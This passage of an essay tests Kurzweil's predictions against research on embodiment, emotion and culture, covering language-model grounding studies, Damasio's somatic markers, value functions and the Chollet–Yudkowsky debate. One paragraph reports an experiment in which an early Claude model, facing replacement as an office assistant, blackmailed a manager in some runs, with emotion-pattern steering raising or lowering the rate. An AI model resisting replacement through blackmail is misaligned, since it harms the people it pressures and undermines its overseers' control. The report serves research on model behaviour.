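Philosophers have since borrowed a test from the study of biological mechanisms to decide whether something is part of a process. It is part of the process if changing it alters the process and changing the process alters it. Sunlight fails the test as a part of plant growth, because shading a plant slows its growth but the plant's growth doesn't affect the Sun. A child's fingers pass as part of her counting, because she counts less well when she has to sit on her hands and uses her fingers more when the sum is harder. However, the heartbeat also passes as part of arithmetic, though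 hardly anyone would call it that. Thinking stops soon after the heart does, and a difficult sum can make the heart beat faster.

The test therefore doesn't settle where thinking ends, but the strong reading of Kurzweil's claim may not depend on where that is. Fingers may be part of how a child counts, but a calculator gets the same answer without them.

### What language models learned without bodies

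If the acquisition thesis says that all intelligence requires a body to develop, language models refute it, at least when intelligence means the ability to get results. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained only on text, could already write working programs, and its successors solve research-level mathematics problems. None of them learned these skills by moving a body or handling objects.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that people with bodies wrote the text. If nobody had ever counted sheep or measured a field, there might have been no mathematics to read about. This is probably true, but it means only that somebody needed a body at some stage. Kurzweil's machines would also inherit what people have written.

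A more promising reply is that the models learned some things much better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several thousand people. Some questions concerned general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others concerned how much people experience the thing through each sense, or through movements of each part of the body. When the researchers first asked the models about sensing and moving, they got replies that the models had no body, so they asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing.

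People also disagree with one another about such ratings. The table gives the number of scales on which each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision, and Gemini's advantage over PaLM followed the same pattern more weakly. This suggests that even a little sensory experience helps. However, the newer models may also have differed in size and other aspects of training, and companies don't publish enough detail to separate the causes.

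Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, which would leave the models little to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend on moving. Only the second supports the acquisition thesis.

*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first. The researchers further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of words. They then measured how closely the model's arrangement of concepts matched the human one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match for English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's match on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

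The training did not give the model a body, so much of what it had lacked was information that people could write down. But the people who supplied the ratings had bodies, and what the model learned was narrow. When Wu and colleagues presented the training as questions and answers, the model's ratings hardly improved.

Newer and larger models still differ from people when nobody tells them what to consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, abstract words such as "justice" and asked for whatever came to mind. The models listed more related words than people do and fewer emotions and inner states. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better. When asked to rate words on given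 scales, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76, not far below the human figure of 0.89.

The models can therefore describe the role of bodies and feelings in human concepts in some detail, but they rarely do so unprompted. One possible reason is that they lack bodies. Another is that developers train them to give informative answers, and people who look up a concept such as justice don't expect a description of how it feels in the body.

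Qiu (2025) is more favourable to learning from text, reporting that language prediction alone can produce concepts organised much like human ones, with patterns that resemble brain activity. The two sets of results are compatible if models learn the overall arrangement of concepts well from text but learn the bodily details badly. Learning from text is also inefficient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that, perhaps because she can see and touch what people are talking about. A body may not be necessary for learning, but it seems to greatly reduce the amount of language a learner needs.

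### Colour without sight

People born blind offer another way to find out what language can teach. The English philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could never really understand colour. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this idea by comparing blind and sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar judgements about made-up objects.

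An earlier study by Kim, Bedny and a colleague suggests how blind people learn such things. It compared what 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults knew about how animals look. The blind adults agreed with sighted people least about colour and considerably more about shape and texture. Sighted people find colour easiest to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they mainly remembered descriptions they had heard. Instead, they seemed to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

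These studies count against the idea that each concept needs its own sensory experience. They are weaker evidence on whether intelligence needs a body at all, because blind people can touch, hear and move. A blind person who has never seen a polar bear has still felt fur and been cold. A language model has no such experience to reason from, so its success with colour words would be more surprising than a blind person's.

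### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, so it seems harder than it is.

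The availability of data may explain as much as evolution does. The internet contains an enormous amount of written reasoning, but nobody has recorded what their fingers felt while they tied their shoelaces. Vision is far older than language, but computers became good at recognising objects once researchers had millions of labelled photographs to train them on.

Brooks made a similar point about touch in a 2025 essay arguing that humanoid robots wouldn't become dexterous by learning from videos. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and a video records none of what they detect. In an experiment he described, a person took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and almost four times as long with numbed fingertips. The person's knowledge of matches hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that the exercise thesis holds for manual skill.

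Robots can practise in simulation instead. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube by giving its software the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand then solved the hardest scrambles about one time in five and easier ones about three times in five. An ordinary program easily worked out which turns to make, and the hand mostly failed by dropping the cube.

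By the end of 2025 robots had improved a great deal, but unevenly. Waymo's driverless taxis had passed 250,000 paid rides a week. Humanoid robots could run, dance and do somersaults. The company Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, but they repeated the same job in the same place, with parts that arrived in the expected position.

Homes are harder because no two are alike. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms it had never been in. Earlier robots could hardly do this, though the new robot often made mistakes. That October another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called Neo. When a reporter from The Wall Street Journal tried it, Neo took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, even though a person wearing a headset was controlling it remotely.

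The operator of that robot had an adult's intelligence and common sense, and could have loaded the dishwasher by hand in seconds. Better AI would therefore not have been enough without better hands and a better sense of touch. This is a more serious problem for the strong reading than any general doubt about whether machines can think, because controlling matter usually involves handling it, and learning mathematics from text does not teach a mind manual skill.

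### Which thesis would count against Kurzweil

Since Kurzweil expects future minds to have virtual or nanoengineered bodies, he could accept the acquisition thesis. His machines could learn from what people have written, practise with robot bodies, and copy a skill from one robot to all the others. A thousand robots practising for a year would collect a thousand years of experience, but they couldn't collect it in an hour. Accepting the thesis would therefore mean a slower timetable but the same predicted outcome.

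The exercise thesis would be a more serious problem for Kurzweil, because it conflicts with the speed he expects. Suppose a mind thinks a million times faster than a person and its arm takes half a second to pick up a cup. To that mind, the movement would seem to last almost six days. If good thinking depended on a steady exchange with a moving body, the mind would spend nearly all its time waiting. Kurzweil can answer that a virtual body could move as fast as the mind thinks. But a mind that practised on simulated cups would learn about real ones only as accurately as the simulation represented them. Nanoscale bodies would be quicker than arms, but they depend on assemblers that nobody has built.

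How much the constitutive thesis matters depends on what counts as a body. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, takes the strictest view. He argues that a robot isn't embodied, however many sensors it has, because it exists to serve whoever designed it, whereas an organism maintains and reproduces itself and has a body shaped by a long evolutionary history with other creatures. By this standard, none of Kurzweil's artificial bodies would count. Bruiger's argument is a reason to doubt that such machines would have purposes of their own, but whether a robot has an evolutionary history has no bearing on whether it could build a dam.

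The constitutive thesis threatens Kurzweil's hopes for people much more. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that a person is a "mind file", a piece of software with no backup. He has kept 50 boxes of his late father's letters, music and other papers, and expects a future AI to combine them with his father's DNA and other people's memories into a program he can talk to. If a living body is part of what a mind is, that program would be an imitation of his father, however well it conversed. Kurzweil accepts that philosophers can argue this, but says the program would be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived.

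## Whether intelligence needs emotion

A machine that can physically do almost anything still has to choose what to do, and many philosophers and psychologists doubt that reasoning alone can make that choice. Reasoning can establish that an umbrella will keep someone dry, but not that staying dry is worth carrying one. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739 that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Reasoning also has no natural stopping point, since every choice has further consequences to consider. If people need emotion to judge what matters and when they have thought enough, an intelligence without emotion might know a great deal and still act badly.

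Kurzweil expects machines to master emotion along with everything else. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), a review of his 2024 book, objects that he overlooks how difficult emotion is to simulate. This difficulty counts against the strong reading only if a machine needs emotion, or something like it, to act well.

### Interruption and relevance

Herbert Simon, an American economist and a pioneer of AI, gave emotion a definite job. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs had no feelings and pursued one goal at a time. Simon assumed that the mind, too, does roughly one thing at a time. Such a mind needs ways to finish a task, and he listed four:

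- **Achievement:** it has reached the goal.
- **Satisficing:** it has found something good enough, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn.
- **Impatience:** it has used up the time allowed, so it takes the best option so far.
- **Discouragement:** it has tried a set of methods and they have all failed.

In Simon's theory, impatience and discouragement are ordinary rules rather than emotions. A program can follow them by counting minutes or failed attempts. He gave emotion the task of interrupting. Some part of the mind monitors for urgent events, such as a loud noise, severe hunger or an alarming memory, and sets the current task aside when one occurs. For example, a beginning cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. With practice, both the interruptions and the signs of emotion become rarer.

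Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) developed this kind of theory by linking emotions to the progress of a person's plans. In their theory, for example, people feel angry when something blocks a plan and sad when an important plan fails. These theories explain why a creature with many needs and one stream of attention would have emotions. They also make emotions look fairly easy to replace, since a smoke alarm can interrupt what people are doing without feeling fear. Simon largely left feelings out of his theory.

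In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the Canadian philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave emotion the harder task of dealing with the frame problem, which AI researchers ran into in the 1960s. Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* illustrates the problem with a machine that has to telephone someone. The machine can't infer that the call will go through unless it has the information that dialling a number doesn't change the number, along with countless other facts of this kind. Logicians have since found ways to state that things stay the same unless something acts on them. But there is still the broader problem of how to tell what is relevant without first examining everything. Dreyfus used a similar regress to argue that thinking needs a body.

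De Sousa answers that emotions make a few features of a situation stand out and keep the rest out of mind. In this respect they resemble perception. Someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer, because vision doesn't draw on everything the person knows. Fear is similarly quick and hard to change. People learn what to fear from what de Sousa calls paradigm scenarios, which are typical situations paired with typical responses, encountered first in childhood and later in stories. Nobody is born afraid of a red light on an instrument panel, but a pilot who sees one come on stops thinking about unrelated things.

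Seager adds that this explains some spectacular failures. He retells a story about a man who was filling a petrol tanker with water to force out the flammable vapour. It was too dark inside to see the water level, so the man lit a cigarette lighter. His mistake was less a failure of logic than a failure to notice the danger.

However, saying that emotion picks out what is relevant doesn't explain how it does so. De Sousa accepts this in his entry on emotion for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he endorses Dylan Evans's criticism that the idea needs a theory of the mechanism. Fear can direct a pilot's attention to the right light only if something has already classified the light as dangerous. Seager's examples of machines that lack this ability are also out of date. He cites the language model GPT-3, which answered "Queen Elizabeth" when asked who was president of the United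 States in 1600. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, and their developers didn't have to build fear or desire into them.

### Damasio's patient Elliot

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to act sensibly comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had been a successful businessman, husband and father. In his thirties, Elliot developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes, mostly from the lower middle part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

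Elliot recovered well. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and his memory and language were normal. But at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, went bankrupt after putting his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice. He told Damasio all this calmly. When he looked at pictures of burning buildings and drowning people, he said that subjects that had once stirred him no longer did.

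In the laboratory, Elliot could list possible responses to awkward social situations and predict their consequences as well as anyone. After one session he said that he still wouldn't know what to do. Another patient with similar damage spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment, then simply agreed when Damasio suggested the second.

Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain such cases ("somatic" means bodily). It has five steps:

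1. A choice turns out well or badly, and the body reacts, for example with a faster heartbeat or a tight stomach.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that kind of situation to that bodily state.
3. When the person later considers a similar choice, this region triggers the state again. It can change the body itself, or it can act only on the brain areas that monitor the body. Damasio calls the shortcut through the brain the "as-if" loop.
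4. The returning state marks the option as good or bad, whether or not the person notices.
5. The person drops the badly marked options and reasons about the few that are left.

Damage to the ventromedial region would prevent steps 2 and 3. A patient would still know the facts about each option, but no option would feel better or worse than another.

One of Simon's stopping rules would have let Damasio's patient choose an appointment without emotion, so his case is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence needs emotion. A program could compare dates for a minute and then take the best one it had found. Elliot's ruin is harder to explain by the lack of a stopping rule, because he didn't deliberate too long over his worst decisions.

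### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce such failures in the laboratory. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ or when the game will end.

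| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in every ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D but lose money in the end. Healthy players usually begin with A and B and gradually move to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep returning to A and B.

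In 1997 Bechara and colleagues had ten healthy people and six patients play the game. Electrodes on the players' hands measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with slight sweating and so indicates arousal. The researchers paused the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, to ask the players what they thought was going on.

After about ten cards, the healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from A or B, although when asked after 20 cards they said they had no idea how the game worked. By about card 50, all of them had a hunch that A and B were riskier. By card 80, seven of the ten could explain why, and the other three chose well anyway. None of the six patients sweated before choosing. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing badly.

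Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide people towards good choices before they know which choices are good. The most striking result is that three patients understood the game and still lost. This appears to show that people can know which choices are good and still not make them, but three patients is a very small sample.

### What players know

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the 1997 questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew. Someone who has a fair idea that deck C is better may not mention it when asked in general terms about the game. They ran the game again, stopping it at the same points, but asked players to rate each deck, estimate what it would pay and say which one they would choose if they had to stay with it. Players who were choosing well nearly always reported knowledge good enough to explain their choices.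 Many had it early, at the stage when, according to the original study, their knowledge was only bodily.

Bechara and colleagues replied that conscious knowledge doesn't rule out bodily signals, which might have helped to produce it. They pointed again to the patients who knew the right answer and didn't act on it. Maia and McClelland hadn't measured skin conductance, so they couldn't show that the signals were absent. But they did show that the game gives no good reason to think the signals come before knowledge.

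Other researchers questioned what the sweating meant. In 2002 Sabrina Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger gains and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, so the response may reflect the size of the stakes rather than a warning. The game also doesn't seem to require signals from the body. In 2004 Hugo Critchley and others tested patients whose nerve disease had stopped their bodies from producing normal changes in heart rate and sweating. The patients played as well as healthy people. Damasio can explain this with the as-if loop, but a theory that predicts success both with and without a bodily reaction is hard to test.

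The patients' losses may have another cause. A and B look like the best decks until the penalties start, so players have to give up an early preference. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to put some penalties near the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people, which suggests that they mainly had trouble changing their minds.

Barnaby Dunn and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2006 and judged the hypothesis plausible but poorly supported by this task. In 2013 Helen Steingroever and colleagues compared several sets of results from healthy players and found that many of them liked deck B, which loses money but rarely imposes a penalty. If healthy people often fail the task, failing it is weak evidence that someone lacks emotion. However, a 2019 analysis of many studies found that players with stronger anticipatory sweating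 tended to do somewhat better, which gives the original idea some support.

Emotion can also make people choose worse. In 2005 Baba Shiv, working with Bechara and Damasio, offered people 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best plan was to bet every time. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in 84 percent of the rounds, and healthy people in only 58 percent, because losses made them cautious. De Sousa's encyclopedia entry lists other failures of emotion, including mistaking fear for sexual attraction and judging past experiences mainly by their peaks and last moments.

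Elliot's life remains good evidence that running one's affairs requires something besides the intelligence that tests measure. It is less clear whether he lacked emotion or an ability to compare the value of different things. Fellows and Farah reported in 2007 that people with ventromedial damage were unusually inconsistent in simple preferences, sometimes choosing one food over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Human brains might assign value through emotion, but a machine could perhaps do it differently.

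### Braga and Logan's case against machines

Communication scholar Adriana Braga and physicist Robert Logan argue in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017) that computers will never be more intelligent than people because human intelligence includes curiosity, desire, purpose, humour and much else that machines lack. The article also appears in *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020), a collection of essays by supporters and critics of the singularity idea.

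Roughly, they argue that only living things act in their own interest, as even bacteria do when they move towards food. In their view, a computer has no self to look after, so it has no purposes of its own. It feels neither pleasure nor pain and has no dopamine, so nothing rewards it for acting or for finding things out. They conclude that it lacks the motivation to be curious, and that it can't make discoveries without curiosity. They mention that IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* without realising it, and didn't celebrate.

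Braga and Logan acknowledge that they chose their list of qualities subjectively, partly because they fear that people will lower their idea of intelligence to fit machines. This is a reasonable concern about how people value one another, but as an argument about what machines can do, it risks settling the question by definition. Watson, for example, won even though it may have missed something by not celebrating.

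As evidence that action requires emotion, they cite the psychologist Abigail Marsh's account of a patient with ventromedial damage who couldn't make decisions, and they sum up the lesson as "No emotions—no actions." But Elliot acted a great deal, starting businesses and getting married. The clinical cases suggest that people with reduced emotion act badly, which is a weaker claim and leaves room for something else to guide action.

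Braga and Logan also argue that programmers would have to supply a machine's curiosity, so it could never exceed human curiosity. The same reasoning would imply that a program can't play Go better than its programmers. Their own article describes one that does, AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself by playing for three days and then beat an earlier champion program in all 100 games. (They credit it to OpenAI, but DeepMind made it.)

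Researchers have built a simple kind of curiosity into machines. In 2018 an OpenAI team rewarded a game-playing program for reaching scenes that it predicted badly, as well as for scoring points. The program beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are so rare that ordinary programs hardly learn anything. But this kind of curiosity can easily trap a program. In another experiment, researchers put a television with randomly changing pictures in a virtual maze. A program rewarded for surprise kept watching it because it could never predict the next picture, whereas a person would probably get bored and leave.

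In an editorial for the same collection, Braga and Logan give an example of human persistence. In 2017, one of the two American gravitational-wave detectors registered what looked like a collision between two neutron stars. Software had rejected the matching signal at the other detector because of a glitch. The physicist Reed Essick searched through the data and found the signal, saving an important discovery. The editors conclude that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence. The story is good evidence that the software was badly suited to an unusual event, but one faulty program is not enough to support a claim about all future AI.

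### Value signals

Braga and Logan conflate whether an intelligent agent needs something that functions like emotion with whether it has to feel anything. Searle's distinction between having a mind and getting results applies here. An agent that controls matter has to rank its options and notice emergencies, but the physical result doesn't depend on whether it feels anything while doing so.

Damasio distinguishes "emotion", the reaction in the body and brain, from "feeling", the experience of that reaction, and he thinks a somatic marker can influence a choice without the person being aware of it. In what he calls the "as-if loop", a signal inside the brain can also stand in for a change in the body. If such a signal is enough for people, a signal inside a computer might serve the same function.

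Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested what that signal might be in *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's November interview with him. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man still spoke well and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name him, but the case closely resembles Elliot's apart from the socks and the cause of the damage. Sutskever said the case suggested to him that emotions act as, or at least adjust, what AI researchers call a value function.

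A value function estimates how well things are likely to turn out from a given situation. Suppose a chess program learns only from the final result. After losing a game, it can't tell which of its moves was the mistake. A program with a value function V can compare its prospects before and after every move:

δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

Here r is any immediate reward from the move, which in chess is usually zero until the end of the game. If V is the chance of winning and a bad move lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1, δ is −0.5. The program learns to avoid such moves without having to finish the game. Sutskever gives the example of a program that works on a mathematical problem for a thousand steps and then determines that its approach is hopeless. With a value function, it can immediately learn not to try that approach next time.

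Value functions can also do some of what de Sousa says emotions do. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. If a value function picks out the three most promising moves each time, only 3^6, or 729, lines remain. The player can ignore the rest without examining them, although this will occasionally miss the best move.

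The formula's δ behaves much like the firing of dopamine cells in the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the formula with recordings of these cells in monkeys that received fruit juice after a light came on. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the pattern, the cells fired at the light instead, and they stopped firing if the expected juice didn't come. Braga and Logan are right that computers have no dopamine, but a computer can calculate nearly the same signal.

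How much a value function adds is uncertain. Patel raised the worry that long chains of reasoning vary so much that it may be very hard to learn which half-finished ones are promising. Sutskever expects researchers to manage it, but he also says that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, only more slowly. When he spoke, leading models were learning to reason mostly from the final score. On his view, a counterpart of emotion makes learning more efficient but isn't strictly necessary.

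A more basic limitation is that a value function only predicts reward, and someone or something else has to determine what counts as a reward. That is easy in chess. For people, evolution did much of it over hundreds of millions of years, but the results can mislead them in new surroundings. Sutskever's example is hunger, which guides people badly where food is plentiful. The designers of a machine meant to run a city, let alone a galaxy, would have to specify what a good outcome is, and Hume's point applies to them too. The machine would also need what Kelly calls calendar time to learn which situations lead to good outcomes.

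### Emotion concepts in language models

Language models may have acquired something like emotion without anyone designing it. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model". They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. They found a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they could strengthen or weaken while the model worked on something else.

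The patterns responded to the meaning of a situation and not just to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the pattern for "calm" grew weaker as the dose rose to dangerous levels. The patterns also predicted the model's stated preference between two activities, and strengthening a pattern while the model processed text about an activity could change that preference. This resembles the role of Damasio's markers, which attach a value to an option before a person chooses.

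The effects on behaviour could be harmful. In one test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that learns from emails that a manager is about to replace it and is having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. A moderate increase in "angry" also led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret for blackmail.

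These experiments are good evidence that the patterns influence what the model does, because the researchers changed the patterns directly. They don't show that the model feels anything. The model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and predicting what an angry person will write next requires some representation of anger. The same patterns also became active when the model was processing other people's emotions, and they mostly tracked what was relevant to the current passage instead of lasting like a mood. A statement from the model that it was sad wouldn't settle the matter either, because its training text included many descriptions of sadness. But the study doesn't show that feeling is absent, because there is no agreed test for it.

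Sarosiek argues that living creatures care about things because they can be hurt and will die, so one of Kurzweil's future minds, being immortal, might process information forever without caring about any of it. Danger explains a lot of human emotion, but an immortal being could still fail at what it was trying to do or lose a friend, and a machine's designers can make it avoid outcomes that don't threaten its existence.

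An unfeeling machine with a good value signal might therefore build a dam, cure a disease or deflect an asteroid. Its lack of feeling would count against a different part of Kurzweil's vision, his expectation that the universe will "wake up" as intelligence spreads through it. Machines that felt nothing could rearrange every galaxy within reach, but no one would be there to experience the result.

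## How far intelligence depends on culture, skill and situation

Kurzweil imagines a thousand brilliant scientists thinking inside a computer. Real scientists also rely on textbooks, instruments, technicians and colleagues, and they spend their first twenty years or more learning from other people. If much of what we call human intelligence comes from these tools and people, a far better brain might achieve less than Kurzweil expects.

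### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this argument in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), an essay he first called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He objects to picturing intelligence as a brain in a jar that engineers can improve without changing anything around it. His argument has four steps:

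1. **Every mind suits a particular body and setting.** A human brain placed in an octopus might never learn to use its eight arms. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human abilities.
2. **The setting limits what a good brain can do.** A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. People with extraordinary IQs today don't take over the world.
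3. **Civilisation solves the hard problems.** It combines billions of brains over thousands of years with books, computers and institutions. Nobody could design a superhuman mind alone, and Chollet expects that no single AI could design one greater than itself.
4. **Civilisation already improves itself without exploding.** People use tools to make better tools, but whenever one part of the system improves, another part holds it back.

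Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He accepts that every learner needs some experience of its surroundings, but says this doesn't mean it needs a lot. He suggests that a machine might take three days to master an octopus's body, and notes that people learn to fly aircraft, which none of their distant ancestors had to do.

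His most convincing argument is about gifted people. Human brains are much alike in size, speed and design, so we can learn little about what a very different mind could do from comparing people with each other. In the same way, the failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would have been a poor reason to predict that humans would never reach the Moon.

Yudkowsky cites two examples to show that one mind can outdo a whole tradition. AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass everything people had learned about Go, and in a 1999 chess game the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online. But AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself inside a computer, and Kasparov had studied other people's chess since childhood. Neither game requires new facts about the physical world.

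The two men also disagree about whether progress has been exponential. Chollet says science advances at a steady pace, while Yudkowsky points to exponential growth in the world economy. They are measuring different things, since an economy can grow by adding workers and factories without any advance in physics. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that physics, mathematics and medicine haven't sped up recently, but he blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow a single AI.

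Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, accepts part of Chollet's argument but thinks that more minds running faster would still make discoveries sooner, which is hard to deny. Chollet gives good reasons to expect bottlenecks but no way to calculate how much they would slow such minds down.

### What Chollet has said since

Chollet defended the essay in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, titled *François Chollet*. He said that many people may be as gifted as Einstein but never meet the right problem at the right time, so they remain like Einstein when he was a patent clerk. He also said that science consumes exponentially more resources to produce discoveries at a constant rate.

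As evidence, he mentioned work by Michael Nielsen and Patrick Collison, who had asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. The comparisons showed no general rise in importance. However, the Nobel committees award at most one prize per field each year, so the comparisons couldn't show whether the number of important discoveries had risen.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Someone who learns a game well in ten rounds is more intelligent by this definition than a program that needs ten million, even if the program ends up playing better. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

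His language about general intelligence has changed. In the 2017 essay he wrote that there is no such thing. In 2019 he said that all intelligence is specialised but has some degree of generality. In 2024 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that "we have general intelligence", and around the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 he told Fast Company Middle East that "a human is generally intelligent".

The change is partly in what he means by "general". In 2017 he meant being good at every possible problem, which nobody is, and later he meant being able to handle unfamiliar ones. He also emphasizes culture less. In the essay he attributes most human ability to it, whereas in the 2024 interview he stresses that people are born knowing very little but able to learn very efficiently, which gives the individual brain a larger role.

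Chollet also now credits machines with some of this ability. In a 2025 post quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, he treats passing the first ARC test as a sign of at least some fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to solve new problems. In the Fast Company interview, he said that models were "lost" in the games of ARC-AGI-3 because the games were new to them. GPT-6 Astra's scores six months later suggest that this weakness was temporary.

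Chollet still doubts that intelligence can grow without limit. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further improvement eventually becomes marginal. If people need 100 examples to learn something and the best possible learner needs 50, no machine can be more than twice as efficient as people. Chollet thinks people are already close to the limit, and that they can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, from external tools.

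Nobody has measured how close people are. Towell, a blogger, also objects that a notebook can store 500 facts but doesn't let anyone consider all 500 together. He argues that AlphaFold succeeded because it could take in thousands of interactions within a protein at once. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself an external tool that biologists now use. That is true, but they are relying on a tool whose reasoning they can't follow. The reply also doesn't establish any limit on what a machine could do with the same tools.

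### Explorers who starved among well-fed people

Human history is a better test of how much individual intelligence can do without culture. People live in deserts, forests and the Arctic but have few genetic adaptations to any of these places. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a public lecture on his 2015 book of the same name, the Harvard evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich (2016) asks whether intelligence explains this. He answers with the stories of explorers who had to rely on their intelligence to survive.

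In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills were returning from the north coast of Australia with John King, their last remaining companion. When they reached their depot at Cooper Creek, the men waiting there had left that morning. The three had almost no food and couldn't fish or hunt well enough to feed themselves. The Yantruwanta, who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a local fern.

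According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, Burke disliked depending on people he considered inferior and rudely refused gifts of food. The explorers tried to make nardoo cakes themselves, but they didn't know to soak the plant, which deprives the body of vitamin B1 if left untreated. Burke and Wills died within about ten weeks of reaching the depot. King went looking for the Yantruwanta, who fed and sheltered him until a rescue party arrived in September.

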